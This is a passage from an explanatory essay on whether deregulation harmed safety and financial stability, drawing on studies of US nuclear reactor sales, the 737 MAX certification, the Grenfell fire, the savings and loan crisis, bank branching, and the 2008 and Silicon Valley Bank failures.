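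Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at market prices. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used forty years of monthly records to compare the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't. They found that deregulation and the accompanying mergers were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. This produced more than 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $2.5 billion, without any new plants. Owning several reactors accounted for only a small part of the gain.

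Owners had a strong incentive to make this improvement. Davis and Wolfram calculate that a typical plant with two reactors earns about $120,000 for each additional hour it runs, almost all of it profit. That gives owners a reason to prevent breakdowns, but it might also lead them to rush repairs or keep running a reactor that ought to be shut down.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested which of these effects was stronger. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in safety at the reactors that utilities kept from the change at the reactors they sold. If unsafe events had fallen by 30 percent at the sold reactors and 20 percent at the others, only the extra 10 percentage points would count in favor of the sales. The subtraction removes improvements that reached every reactor in the country, such as better equipment.

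Safety improved on all four measures Hausman reports. The reactors sold to independent companies had fewer malfunctions leading to unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are uncommon. Davis and Wolfram also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. That result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but it ruled out an increase of more than 5 percent.

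*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects what it identifies as problems in the data and methods of this research and finds a much smaller reduction in emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect is no longer statistically significant. It is therefore doubtful that selling the reactors made them safer, though these studies show no sign of the increased danger that critics had feared.

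These measures provide little evidence about the risk of a meltdown. If the yearly chance of a severe accident at a reactor were 1 in 10,000 and selling the reactor doubled it, the 48 reactors would still have about a 91 percent chance of going ten years without a severe accident, compared with 95 percent if the risk had not changed. Ten years without one would therefore barely distinguish the two cases. Hausman reasonably assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophic one, but nobody can check this directly.

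### What licensing and inspection contributed

In Hausman's explanation, the good safety record depends on federal regulation. Owners in competitive markets lose a lot of money when a reactor stops, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, can shut down an unsafe plant. Owners therefore have a financial reason to keep well within the safety rules. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules, or at a plant about to close, where the owner has few future profits to protect.

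At least two NRC employees, called resident inspectors, work full-time at every nuclear plant. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from workers. They must disclose any existing relationships with plant staff, and the agency discourages socializing with them. No inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the program to a trial in 1974. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, sped up its expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector. The program was already more than twenty years old when utilities began selling their reactors.

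Federal licensing had also become much stricter by then. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) describes how activists, courts and Congress broke up the close relationship among the commission, the utilities and a friendly congressional committee. In 1971 a federal court ordered the commission to prepare its own environmental reviews. The average wait for an operating license rose from 21 months for reactors licensed before the ruling to 46 months for those under review at the time.

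Benson finds that reactors whose reviews were 10 percent longer later reported roughly 4 percent fewer minor safety incidents a month, after adjusting for the reactor's age, technology and other conditions. Benson is explicit that the data can't establish the cause of this correlation. An earlier study of licensing by Linda Cohen makes it more plausible that the extra time was useful. Regulators rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections that outside groups raised in public hearings. But cases in which someone raised the risk of accidents took 11 months longer, and Cohen concluded that regulators delayed mainly because they were unsure whether the reactors were safe.

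Long reviews were also expensive because utilities had to pay interest on plants that weren't yet earning anything. High interest rates and construction costs led them to abandon many unfinished reactors. Benson's estimate covers only minor incidents, so it can't show whether the extra safety was worth the expense.

### How Boeing came to certify its own plane

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. This is delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a firm's own staff, or someone the firm pays, check compliance with safety rules. For decades the FAA appointed these employees and dealt with them directly. Under a system it created in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the company selected them, and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees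 worked in this program, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

Delegation has advantages. A manufacturer's engineers know the plane best, and the FAA relied on them throughout the decades when flying became much safer. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new fuel-efficient plane from Airbus. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which could push its nose up too steeply in certain maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would repeatedly push it down, and the pilots would have to work out why.

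In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a report on how the FAA came to approve this design. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

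The following year Boeing employees discussed how to describe the software. If they presented it as a new function, regulators might require more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for its pilots.

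In 2016, after test flights, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this when they agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In an internal survey that year, 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Governments around the world then grounded the plane.

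The committee blamed Boeing's faulty engineering assumptions and secrecy, and very poor oversight by the FAA. Delegation was only part of the problem. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including one about protecting the cables that control the MAX's rudder. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had met the certification rules. The committee argued that if a model that met the rules could crash twice in five months, the system needed repair.

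Congress had been moving toward more delegation, and a law that took effect three weeks before the first crash encouraged the FAA to hand more of its work to manufacturers. Congress reversed direction with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act gave the FAA authority to approve the employees a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and assigned FAA advisers to them. It made it illegal to interfere with those employees' work and required manufacturers to disclose important information about systems like MCAS. It also limited what the FAA may delegate before its own staff have reviewed a new design's critical features.

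Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes. The grounding cost it roughly $20 billion, about eleven times the FAA's estimate of the annual cost of doing all the certification work itself. But the savings on training and development came early and were easy to count, while the loss was uncertain and came years later. A nuclear plant's owner loses money the day a reactor stops, which may be why competition encouraged more caution in nuclear power.

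### The rules behind the Grenfell Tower fire

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story public housing block in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A renovation completed the year before had covered the tower in panels made of two thin sheets of aluminum with a layer of polyethylene, a highly flammable plastic, between them.

English building regulations already required a building's outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. The regulations didn't specify which materials were adequate, so builders turned to official guidance. The guidance accepted panels whose surface met a fire standard called Class 0. An aluminum surface could easily meet that standard, even with flammable plastic behind it.

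The final report of the Grenfell Tower inquiry, published in September 2024, found that the government had received warnings about combustible cladding for more than twenty-five years. Cladding had spread fires up tower blocks in England in 1991 and in Scotland in 1999. In 2001 the government had a polyethylene panel similar to Grenfell's tested, and it burned violently. Officials kept the result confidential and did not tighten the guidance. Scotland strengthened its own rules in 2005.

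Another warning came after a 2009 fire killed six people in Lakanal House, also a London tower block. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to review its fire guidance. The housing department planned to publish a new edition in 2016–17 but had not done so when Grenfell burned.

Reducing regulation was by then a central policy of the government. From 2011 a department that imposed a new regulatory cost on business had to remove an equal one, and from 2013 it had to remove one twice as large. The rule counted only costs to business, so the benefit of preventing fires could not offset the cost of a new regulation. The inquiry found that the agenda of reducing regulation dominated the housing department so thoroughly that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded." Eric Pickles, the minister in charge from 2010 to 2015, testified that the policy had not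 applied to fire safety guidance, but the inquiry found that officials' testimony and documents from the time contradicted this.

The deregulation agenda explains why the government failed to correct the guidance after 2010, but not why the guidance was dangerous. The inquiry also found systematic dishonesty among the manufacturers. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, passed a fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, and then sold the product without disclosing the boards. The laboratory that ran the test belonged to the government until 1997. After privatization, it earned fees from the companies whose products it tested.

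The local council's building inspectors could have stopped the renovation, but they did not examine the design or materials properly. These inspectors were public employees, although a 1984 law allowed builders to hire private ones instead. The inquiry saw a conflict of interest in that arrangement because inspectors had a commercial reason to keep their customers happy.

The government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new high-rise apartment buildings in 2018. A 2022 law created a Building Safety Regulator and ended developers' right to choose who inspects their tall buildings. But approvals under the new system, which were supposed to take twelve weeks, have often taken several times as long, delaying the construction and repair of apartment buildings.

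### Is it enough to keep the safety rules?

Supporters of deregulation often argue that freeing prices is safe as long as the safety rules remain. The safety records of airlines, railroads and nuclear plants mostly support that claim. But the 737 MAX went through full certification, and the law required Grenfell's walls to resist fire. In both cases, the people enforcing the rules either lacked information held by companies or other officials, or had reasons not to press for it.

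A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can read the logs and watch repairs without waiting for the company to report a problem. Unlike a Boeing employee acting for the FAA, the inspector doesn't depend on the company for a salary or career. The two systems differed in this access and independence rather than in their written rules. If the NRC had let each plant's owner choose the resident inspectors, Hausman's results would be much less reassuring, even with the same safety regulations.

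The NRC is now reducing some of this checking. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that changes adopted in 2025 and March 2026, along with proposed changes to security inspections, will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. The agency argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that many inspections take a lot of staff time and find very little. Moving inspectors from low risks to high ones could even improve safety.

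Critics are at least as worried about the agency's independence as about the cut in hours. In Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency…* (2026), a CNN report written when the cuts were still proposed, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane objects to a change that lets the White House review the agency's safety rules. She points to Japan, where regulators effectively let the Fukushima plant inspect itself before its 2011 meltdown. An NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed, although the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

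Few inspection findings may mean that a plant is safe, or that its managers fix problems because they expect an inspector. The NRC's spokesperson told CNN that the agency could adjust inspection hours later, based on plants' safety performance. That should work for problems common enough to show up in the statistics, such as faulty valves or poor record-keeping, but the risk of a meltdown could rise for years without showing up there.

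## Why did freeing finance bring growth in some cases and bailouts in others?

When American states let banks open branches more freely, the banks made fewer bad loans and state incomes probably grew faster. Congress and federal regulators also loosened the rules for savings and loan associations during the same period, but more than a thousand of them failed, at a cost of about $153 billion. Both kinds of lender held government-insured deposits, so insurance alone can't explain the difference. Many savings and loans were already insolvent when the rules were loosened, so their owners had little of their own money left to lose, and regulators let them stay open.

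### The squeeze that came before deregulation

A savings and loan association (S&L) took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as home mortgages, usually at a rate fixed for decades. This was profitable as long as the mortgages earned more than the deposits cost. If an S&L held mortgages paying 7 percent and had to start paying depositors 10 percent, it lost money until homeowners repaid the old loans.

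Federal rules had pushed the industry into this position. Until 1981 the government barred S&Ls from offering adjustable-rate mortgages. From 1966 it also capped the interest they could pay depositors, which held down their costs. Bert Ely, a banking consultant, was one of the first people to predict publicly that the S&Ls' insurer would go bankrupt. He argues in *Savings and Loan Crisis* that the interest cap let the industry put off its problem for another fifteen years.

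In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began restricting the money supply. Short-term interest rates, which had been about 9 percent that June, passed 15 percent the following March. Savers moved their money out of capped accounts and into money market funds, which could pay more. By 1981 the average S&L was paying a percentage point more for its funds than it earned on its mortgages.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* reports that the industry's capital fell from 5.3 percent of its assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. (In those years the FDIC insured ordinary banks but not S&Ls.) By the end of 1982, 415 S&Ls with $220 billion in assets were insolvent. That count valued mortgages at what borrowers owed. Using the prices investors would have paid for the mortgages, Ely puts the whole industry's net worth at minus $100 billion.

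So the first wave of losses came mainly from old regulations and high interest rates. Walker (2017) goes further in *Unleashing the Financial Sector*, arguing that structural changes in American finance had put the industry into a crisis in 1966 that it never recovered from. In that account, deregulation worsened the eventual collapse but did not start it.

### What the government loosened

A federal commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration adamantly opposed spending public money to close them. Many officials believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell, and they hoped that S&Ls with more freedom could earn their way back to health.

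A law passed in 1980, before Reagan took office, had already begun to phase out the caps on deposit rates. It also let S&Ls issue credit cards and lend developers money to buy land and build on it. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 removed the limit on how large a loan could be relative to the property's value, so an S&L could finance a developer's entire project. Official commissions had recommended many of these freedoms since the early 1970s, along with deposit insurance reform and stronger supervision, but Congress adopted the freedoms without those protections.

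The 1980 law raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. According to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, inflation would have justified about $60,000, but House and Senate negotiators settled on the higher figure in a little-noticed late-night meeting. Many people later blamed this decision for the crisis. Ely thinks it made only a slight difference, since a saver could already insure $200,000 by opening accounts at five S&Ls, rather than the two needed under the new limit.

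Weaker capital requirements mattered more. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated S&Ls, cut the minimum from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent by January 1982. New S&Ls had twenty years to reach even that level. Someone with $2 million could therefore open one and grow it to $1.3 billion in assets within a year, with capital of about 15 cents for every $100 of assets. Commercial bank regulators, by contrast, imposed mandatory capital minimums in 1980–81.

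New accounting rules made even this capital partly fictional. Suppose a company took over an S&L with assets worth $5 billion and debts of $6 billion. The missing $1 billion went on the books as an asset called goodwill and counted as capital. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up about two-thirds of the capital that S&Ls reported to their regulator, the Bank Board. The Board could usually act only on reported capital, so its own accounting rules kept it from closing insolvent lenders.

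The Bank Board was also a weak supervisor. In 1984 it paid its examiners an average of $24,775, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and the S&Ls regularly hired away the experienced ones. Until 1987 these examiners couldn't force an S&L to set money aside promptly for loans that looked unlikely to be repaid. The officials who were supposed to act on their findings worked for regional banks that the S&Ls owned. When one regional office moved from Arkansas to Dallas in 1983, examinations in its district fell by a third, just as lending in Texas was starting to grow rapidly.

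Some states were even more permissive. From 1983, California let its state-chartered S&Ls invest without limit in real estate, partly to win back lenders that had switched to federal charters. The state collected fees from the S&Ls it chartered, while the federal insurer bore most of the risk.

### Growth and delay

Between 1982 and 1985, S&L assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as bank assets. To grow, an S&L only had to offer a slightly higher interest rate, and brokers would send it insured deposits from all over the country. Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in assets in two years, and failed in 1984.

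Some officials had counted on interest rates falling. Rates did fall in 1983, and many traditional S&Ls became profitable again. But S&Ls that were still insolvent held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and the government let them keep growing. Many swapped the risk of rising interest rates for the risk that developers would not repay. Oil prices and southwestern property values then collapsed. A 1986 tax law also withdrew benefits that had encouraged commercial building since 1981.

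In 1987 Congress let the insurer borrow $10.8 billion, though Ely thinks it might have needed as much as $40 billion. The industry had lobbied hard against a larger amount. A real cleanup began only in 1989, when Congress abolished the Bank Board and the insurer and provided tax money to pay depositors.

Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* gives the most careful estimate. It reports that 1,043 S&Ls with $519 billion in assets failed from 1986 to 1995, at a total cost of $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of that and the industry paid $29.1 billion. An earlier government audit put the total at about $160 billion. Some figures ran as high as $500 billion, but most of the difference came from adding decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut compare this to saying that a $100,000 house costs more than $300,000 because the buyer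 took out a mortgage.

The increase from $25 billion to $153 billion overstates the damage done after 1983, because money owed in 1983 would have grown with interest anyway. Ely attributes more than half of the eventual losses to compound interest on losses S&Ls had already suffered. Much of the rest came from money spent on offices and shopping centers that nobody needed.

### Why an insolvent lender gambles

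Suppose an insured S&L's debts exceed its assets by $5 million. If the government closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $5 million. The S&L could instead make a risky investment with a 30% chance of gaining $20 million and a 70% chance of losing $20 million. On average, the investment loses $8 million (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 20 = −8).

The owners should still want to make it. If it succeeds, they own an S&L worth $15 million. If it fails, the S&L is worth minus $25 million, but the owners aren't legally liable for its debts, so they again get nothing. Their expected gain is 0.3 × $15 million, or $4.5 million. The insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to 0.7 × $25 million, or $17.5 million. Of that $12.5 million increase, $4.5 million goes to the owners and the other $8 million is lost.

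If the same S&L had started with $10 million of its owners' money, they would do better to refuse the investment. Refusing would leave them with $10 million, while accepting would give them a 30 percent chance of $30 million, worth $9 million on average. The investment stops being attractive once the owners have about $8.6 million at stake. This is why it was so dangerous to lower capital requirements and widen investment powers at the same time.

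This moral hazard affects depositors as well as owners. Insured savers can simply choose the S&L that pays the most, without checking whether it is sound as uninsured savers would. The insurer could have discouraged the gamble by charging risky S&Ls more, but it charged every S&L the same rate.

Competition then spread the damage. Insolvent S&Ls in Texas bid so aggressively for deposits that even sound lenders there had to pay at least half a percentage point more than lenders elsewhere. Banks that lost business to reckless S&Ls began to copy their lending terms. Competition among Texas lenders in the mid-1980s often rewarded the one with the least to lose, whereas among airlines it tended to reward the company with the lowest costs.

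### Gambling or looting?

Akerlof and Romer (1993) argue in *Looting* that many owners of failed S&Ls had planned to take money out and let the lender fail, rather than hoping that luck would save it.

Their model compares the true value of an S&L with the amount its owners can legally or safely take out of it. Suppose an S&L is worth $10 million. If regulations let its owners withdraw only $6 million, they do best by running it well, but if inflated accounts let them withdraw $15 million, they do best by taking the money and leaving the insurer with the debts. They have no reason to care whether a loan is sound, as long as it makes current profits look high. Unlike the gambler, they don't need luck, and they can loot a solvent S&L as easily as an insolvent one.

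Construction lending let an S&L report income before the borrower had paid anything. In the FDIC's example, a developer wants $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest and with a 4 percent fee. The S&L lends $1.28 million and uses the extra $280,000 to pay itself the fee and interest. It can report that money as income and pay dividends out of it. No default can occur for two years, even if the project is worthless. An S&L could also hide earlier bad loans by making new ones, which is one reason the worst S&Ls grew so fast.

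Akerlof and Romer's best evidence is how careless the lenders were. A lender who gambles on a building project still wants it to succeed, so they would check the borrower's finances and keep proper records. Many failed S&Ls did neither, and some didn't ask borrowers to fill out an application. At Empire, the owners and friendly developers sold land back and forth at rising prices, which gave an appraiser evidence that the land was valuable. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to people who brought in new "developers" whose financial statements would satisfy an examiner.

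The share of the total cost that came from looting is much less certain. Akerlof and Romer add up the cost of resolving the S&Ls where investigators most strongly suspected fraud and get $54 billion, which they call an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Ely puts the cost of crime at only $5 billion, about 3 percent of the total, and argues that criminals could cost taxpayers money only because regulators had left insolvent S&Ls open. The two figures measure different things. An S&L where someone stole $10 million might also have lost $200 million on bad loans, and some of the practices that Akerlof and Romer call looting were legal.

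The difference between mutual and shareholder-owned S&Ls is better evidence that incentives mattered. Mutuals were owned by their depositors, and a mutual's manager couldn't easily pocket the profits from a risky strategy and might lose the job if it failed. Until 1982, a federally chartered S&L with shareholders needed at least 400 of them, and none could own more than 10 percent of the stock. The Bank Board then let one person own the whole company. Akerlof and Romer cite Benjamin Esty's finding that 26.8 percent of shareholder-owned S&Ls failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutuals. They estimate that if every S&L had behaved like a mutual, the crisis would have cost a little under $60 billion in 1993 dollars instead of $140 billion.

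That comparison isn't a clean experiment, since ambitious owners may have chosen the form that allowed them to take risks. But a second comparison supports the same conclusion. Mutual savings banks had similar mortgages and suffered the same interest-rate squeeze, but the FDIC supervised them. It limited their activities, gave some extra time, and closed or merged others. It spent about $7 billion on them from 1981 to 1986. Savings banks had a quarter of the S&Ls' assets, so the same approach might have resolved the S&L crisis for about $28 billion. That estimate is probably somewhat low, because savings banks were concentrated in the Northeast, far from the Texas oil bust.

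### Letting banks open branches

For most of the twentieth century, American states also limited where banks could do business. As late as 1975, only 14 states let a bank open branches throughout the state, and 12 allowed no branches at all. Supporters warned that large banks would become too powerful without these limits, but the limits also protected badly run local banks from better-run competitors.

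States removed the limits at different times, mostly between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. This let economists compare states that had changed their rules with states that had not yet, much as Hausman compared nuclear reactors.

*The Finance-Growth Nexus* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1996) used this method and found that incomes and output per person grew significantly faster after states allowed branching. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, also by Jayaratne and Strahan, puts the increase at 0.51 percentage points a year for personal income, when average growth was 1.6 percent. Twenty-nine of the 35 states that changed their rules did better than those that did not.

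The data are consistent with an increase in annual income growth of anywhere from 0.06 to 0.97 percentage points. Growth was about 0.35 points higher in each of the first two five-year periods, which would make incomes roughly 3.6 percent higher after a decade. After that, the estimate falls to 0.17 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Lending did not jump after states allowed branching. It should have if states had made the change because they expected a boom and wanted banks ready to finance it. But the quality of loans improved. The share that banks wrote off as losses fell from 1.2 percent to 0.6 percent, though the drop was much smaller in some of the economists' other estimates. The average interest rate on loans fell from 11.5 to 11.1 percent, so borrowers received most of the savings.

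Most of the improvement seems to have come from good banks taking business from bad ones, since banks that were better at choosing borrowers could now lend in more towns. Jayaratne and Strahan identified the most profitable banks in each state, which held about half of its bank assets. Before deregulation, the share held by such banks rose by only 1.8 percentage points in six years, compared with 8.5 points after it.

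*Finance and Sources of Growth* (Jerzmanowski, 2016) finds that productivity growth in manufacturing also accelerated, which suggests that the measured growth did not come only from banking. A larger financial industry would raise a state's output even if no other business benefited.

The freedom to open branches let banks expand into new areas, but it didn't lower their capital requirements or let them invest in casinos and wind farms, as some S&Ls did. It may have made them safer, because a bank with branches in many towns can survive a recession in one of them, but it didn't guarantee that they would avoid a crisis. New Hampshire allowed statewide branching in 1987, just before New England's property market collapsed, and was one of the few states where loan losses rose relative to the rest of the country.

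The evidence for letting banks cross state lines is weaker. Most states allowed this at about the same time, so they are hard to compare, and Jayaratne and Strahan found no improvement after adjusting for the condition of each state's economy.

### What happened in other countries

Chile freed its banks in the 1970s and had a banking collapse in 1982. From 1979 to 1981 the government fixed the peso's exchange rate against the dollar. Chilean banks could borrow dollars abroad at about 15 percent and lend them to Chilean companies at 20 percent, while loans in pesos earned about 50 percent. A company could make a large profit by borrowing dollars and lending pesos, but if the peso fell, it couldn't repay its bank.

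Regulators had anticipated this and required banks to match their dollar debts with dollar loans. The banks complied by lending dollars to local companies, including some that had the same owners as the banks. On paper the banks had no currency risk, but their borrowers did. When the peso fell, the banks failed and the government took on their foreign debts. Akerlof and Romer note that the cautiously run state bank and the local branches of foreign banks remained solvent, which suggests that economic conditions alone did not cause the other banks to fail.

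*The Twin Crises* (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1996) found that financial liberalization usually came before banking crises, as it did in Chile, and helped predict them. The 1999 version covered 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. In 18 of the 26 banking crises, the country had liberalized its financial system within the previous five years. But so many countries liberalized in this period that many crises would have followed a recent liberalization by coincidence, so the count alone is weak evidence that liberalization caused them.

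*Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility* (1998), by Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, covers 53 countries from 1980 to 1995, including years without crises, and treats a country as liberalized once it had freed interest rates. Crises were more likely in liberalized systems, even after adjustment for conditions such as growth and inflation. The added risk was smaller in countries with little corruption, reliable courts and respect for the law. Banks' franchise value, the worth of their future profits, also tended to be lower in liberalized markets, so owners had less to lose if a bank failed. This suggests that a government should build capable supervisors and courts before freeing its banks, although building these institutions can take many years.

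A country might reasonably accept more crises in exchange for faster growth. Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann estimated both effects in *Decomposing the Effects of Financial Liberalization* (2006), using data from about 60 countries from 1980 to 2002. They estimated that, on average, liberalization directly raised growth in income per person by about 1.2 percentage points a year, while more frequent crises lowered it by about 0.2 points.

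This is the best statistical case for freeing finance despite the danger, but governments often liberalize while they're also opening up trade or controlling inflation, which makes the effects hard to separate. The data also stop before the 2008 crisis, the most expensive in the history of the rich countries. And the average doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bank shareholders and successful borrowers may receive much of the extra growth, whereas a crisis falls heavily on taxpayers and on workers who lose their jobs.

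### How much of the 2008 crisis does deregulation explain?

In the early 2000s, American lenders made millions of mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Banks bundled the loans into securities, and rating agencies gave most of these securities their highest grade. Financial companies bought them with borrowed money that they often had to repay within days or weeks. When house prices fell, the companies' own lenders refused to renew the loans. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and panic spread through the world's financial system.

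The repeal of the Glass–Steagall Act explains little about why the 2008 financial crisis started, though many people blame it. The 1933 law had separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell and trade securities. In 1999 Congress let one company own both. The investment banks that failed or nearly failed in 2008, including Lehman and Bear Stearns, had not merged with large deposit-taking banks. Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail, lost its money on ordinary mortgages, which the old law had always allowed. The repeal even helped the rescue, because it let JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns and Bank of America buy Merrill Lynch. The best example for those who blame the repeal is Citigroup, which had combined the two businesses and needed $45 billion from the government. The repeal partly explains how Citigroup became so large.

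The case against unregulated derivatives is stronger. One such derivative, the credit default swap, works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the bond defaults. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the agency that oversees futures markets, proposed considering new rules for privately traded derivatives. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposed the idea, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these derivatives from regulation.

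AIG, a large insurance company, used this freedom to sell swaps on nearly $80 billion of securities backed mostly by mortgages. A company selling ordinary insurance must hold reserves to pay claims, but AIG's swaps business didn't have to. When the securities lost value, its customers demanded cash as collateral, and AIG couldn't pay. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue the company, though it recovered the money with a profit. Without the swaps, AIG would have been much less dangerous, but the bad mortgages would still have existed and someone would have lost money on them. The 2000 law was also only partly deregulation in the strict sense. It removed some legal restrictions, but it mainly stopped regulators from writing new ones for a young market.

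Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to settle such questions, but its members disagreed. The six Democratic appointees concluded in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. They wrote that thirty years of deregulation and self-regulation "had stripped away key safeguards." They put much of the blame on officials who didn't use the powers they had. A 1994 law let the Federal Reserve ban unfair mortgage lending by any company, including lenders that no federal agency examined, but the Fed waited until July 2008 to adopt strong rules. The majority also criticized federal regulators for overriding state laws against abusive mortgages.

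Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought this account too narrow. Britain, Spain and Ireland had housing bubbles too, and large banks failed in several European countries with different rules from America's. They blamed ten causes, beginning with plentiful cheap credit around the world. The European cases are a serious objection to any explanation based only on American law, but they don't rule out weak regulation as a cause, since European supervisors also let banks borrow heavily and buy American mortgage securities.

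The fourth Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. He counted 27 million risky mortgages, half of all mortgages in the country, and argued that federal targets for lending to poorer households had created the demand for them. The targets applied mainly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought mortgages from lenders. The majority responded by comparing loans to borrowers with similarly low credit scores. At the end of 2008, 6.2 percent of those that Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments, compared with 28.3 percent of those that private firms had turned into securities. The worst loans had mostly gone through the private market. Still, Fannie and Freddie had borrowed heavily with the help of an assumed government guarantee, and both needed a rescue.

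Badly designed rules also contributed. A bank needed about $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. Regulators had in effect encouraged banks to exchange loans they understood for securities whose safety they relied on rating agencies to judge. The banks that created the securities paid the agencies to rate them, much as manufacturers paid the laboratory that tested their cladding.

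Mont Pelerin Review's *Deregulation Worked*, an essay that generally defends the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, says financial deregulation had mixed results. It blames the 2008 crisis on partial liberalization combined with moral hazard, because banks expected taxpayers to rescue them. This explanation fits Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Citigroup better than Lehman, whose lenders withdrew their money because they were not sure of a rescue.

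Repealed laws therefore explain only a modest part of the crisis. A larger part came from lending and trading that had grown up outside the old bank rules and that neither Congress nor the regulators brought under them. One attempt at voluntary oversight also failed. In 2004 the SEC began supervising the five largest investment banks under a program they could choose to join. By September 2008 three of them had failed or sold themselves to avoid failing. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, a Republican who had long favored deregulation, said it was abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work" and closed the program that month.

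### Silicon Valley Bank and the 2018 loosening

After the crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter standards on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Smaller banks complained that they faced the same rules as Wall Street giants. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which the standards applied automatically to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve eased its requirements for many banks below that size.

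Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 to about $211 billion. It put much of the new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the bonds lost value, much as the S&Ls' mortgages had forty years earlier. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, but the government protected all of them. The FDIC initially estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $20 billion, which it recovered by charging other banks.

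A review published that April, led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed the failure first on the bank's managers and second on the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. It also concluded that the looser rules had weakened standards and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had about 9 percent fewer easily sold assets than required in December 2022. It would also have had to subtract $1.9 billion of bond losses from its reported capital. Either problem might have forced it to act sooner.

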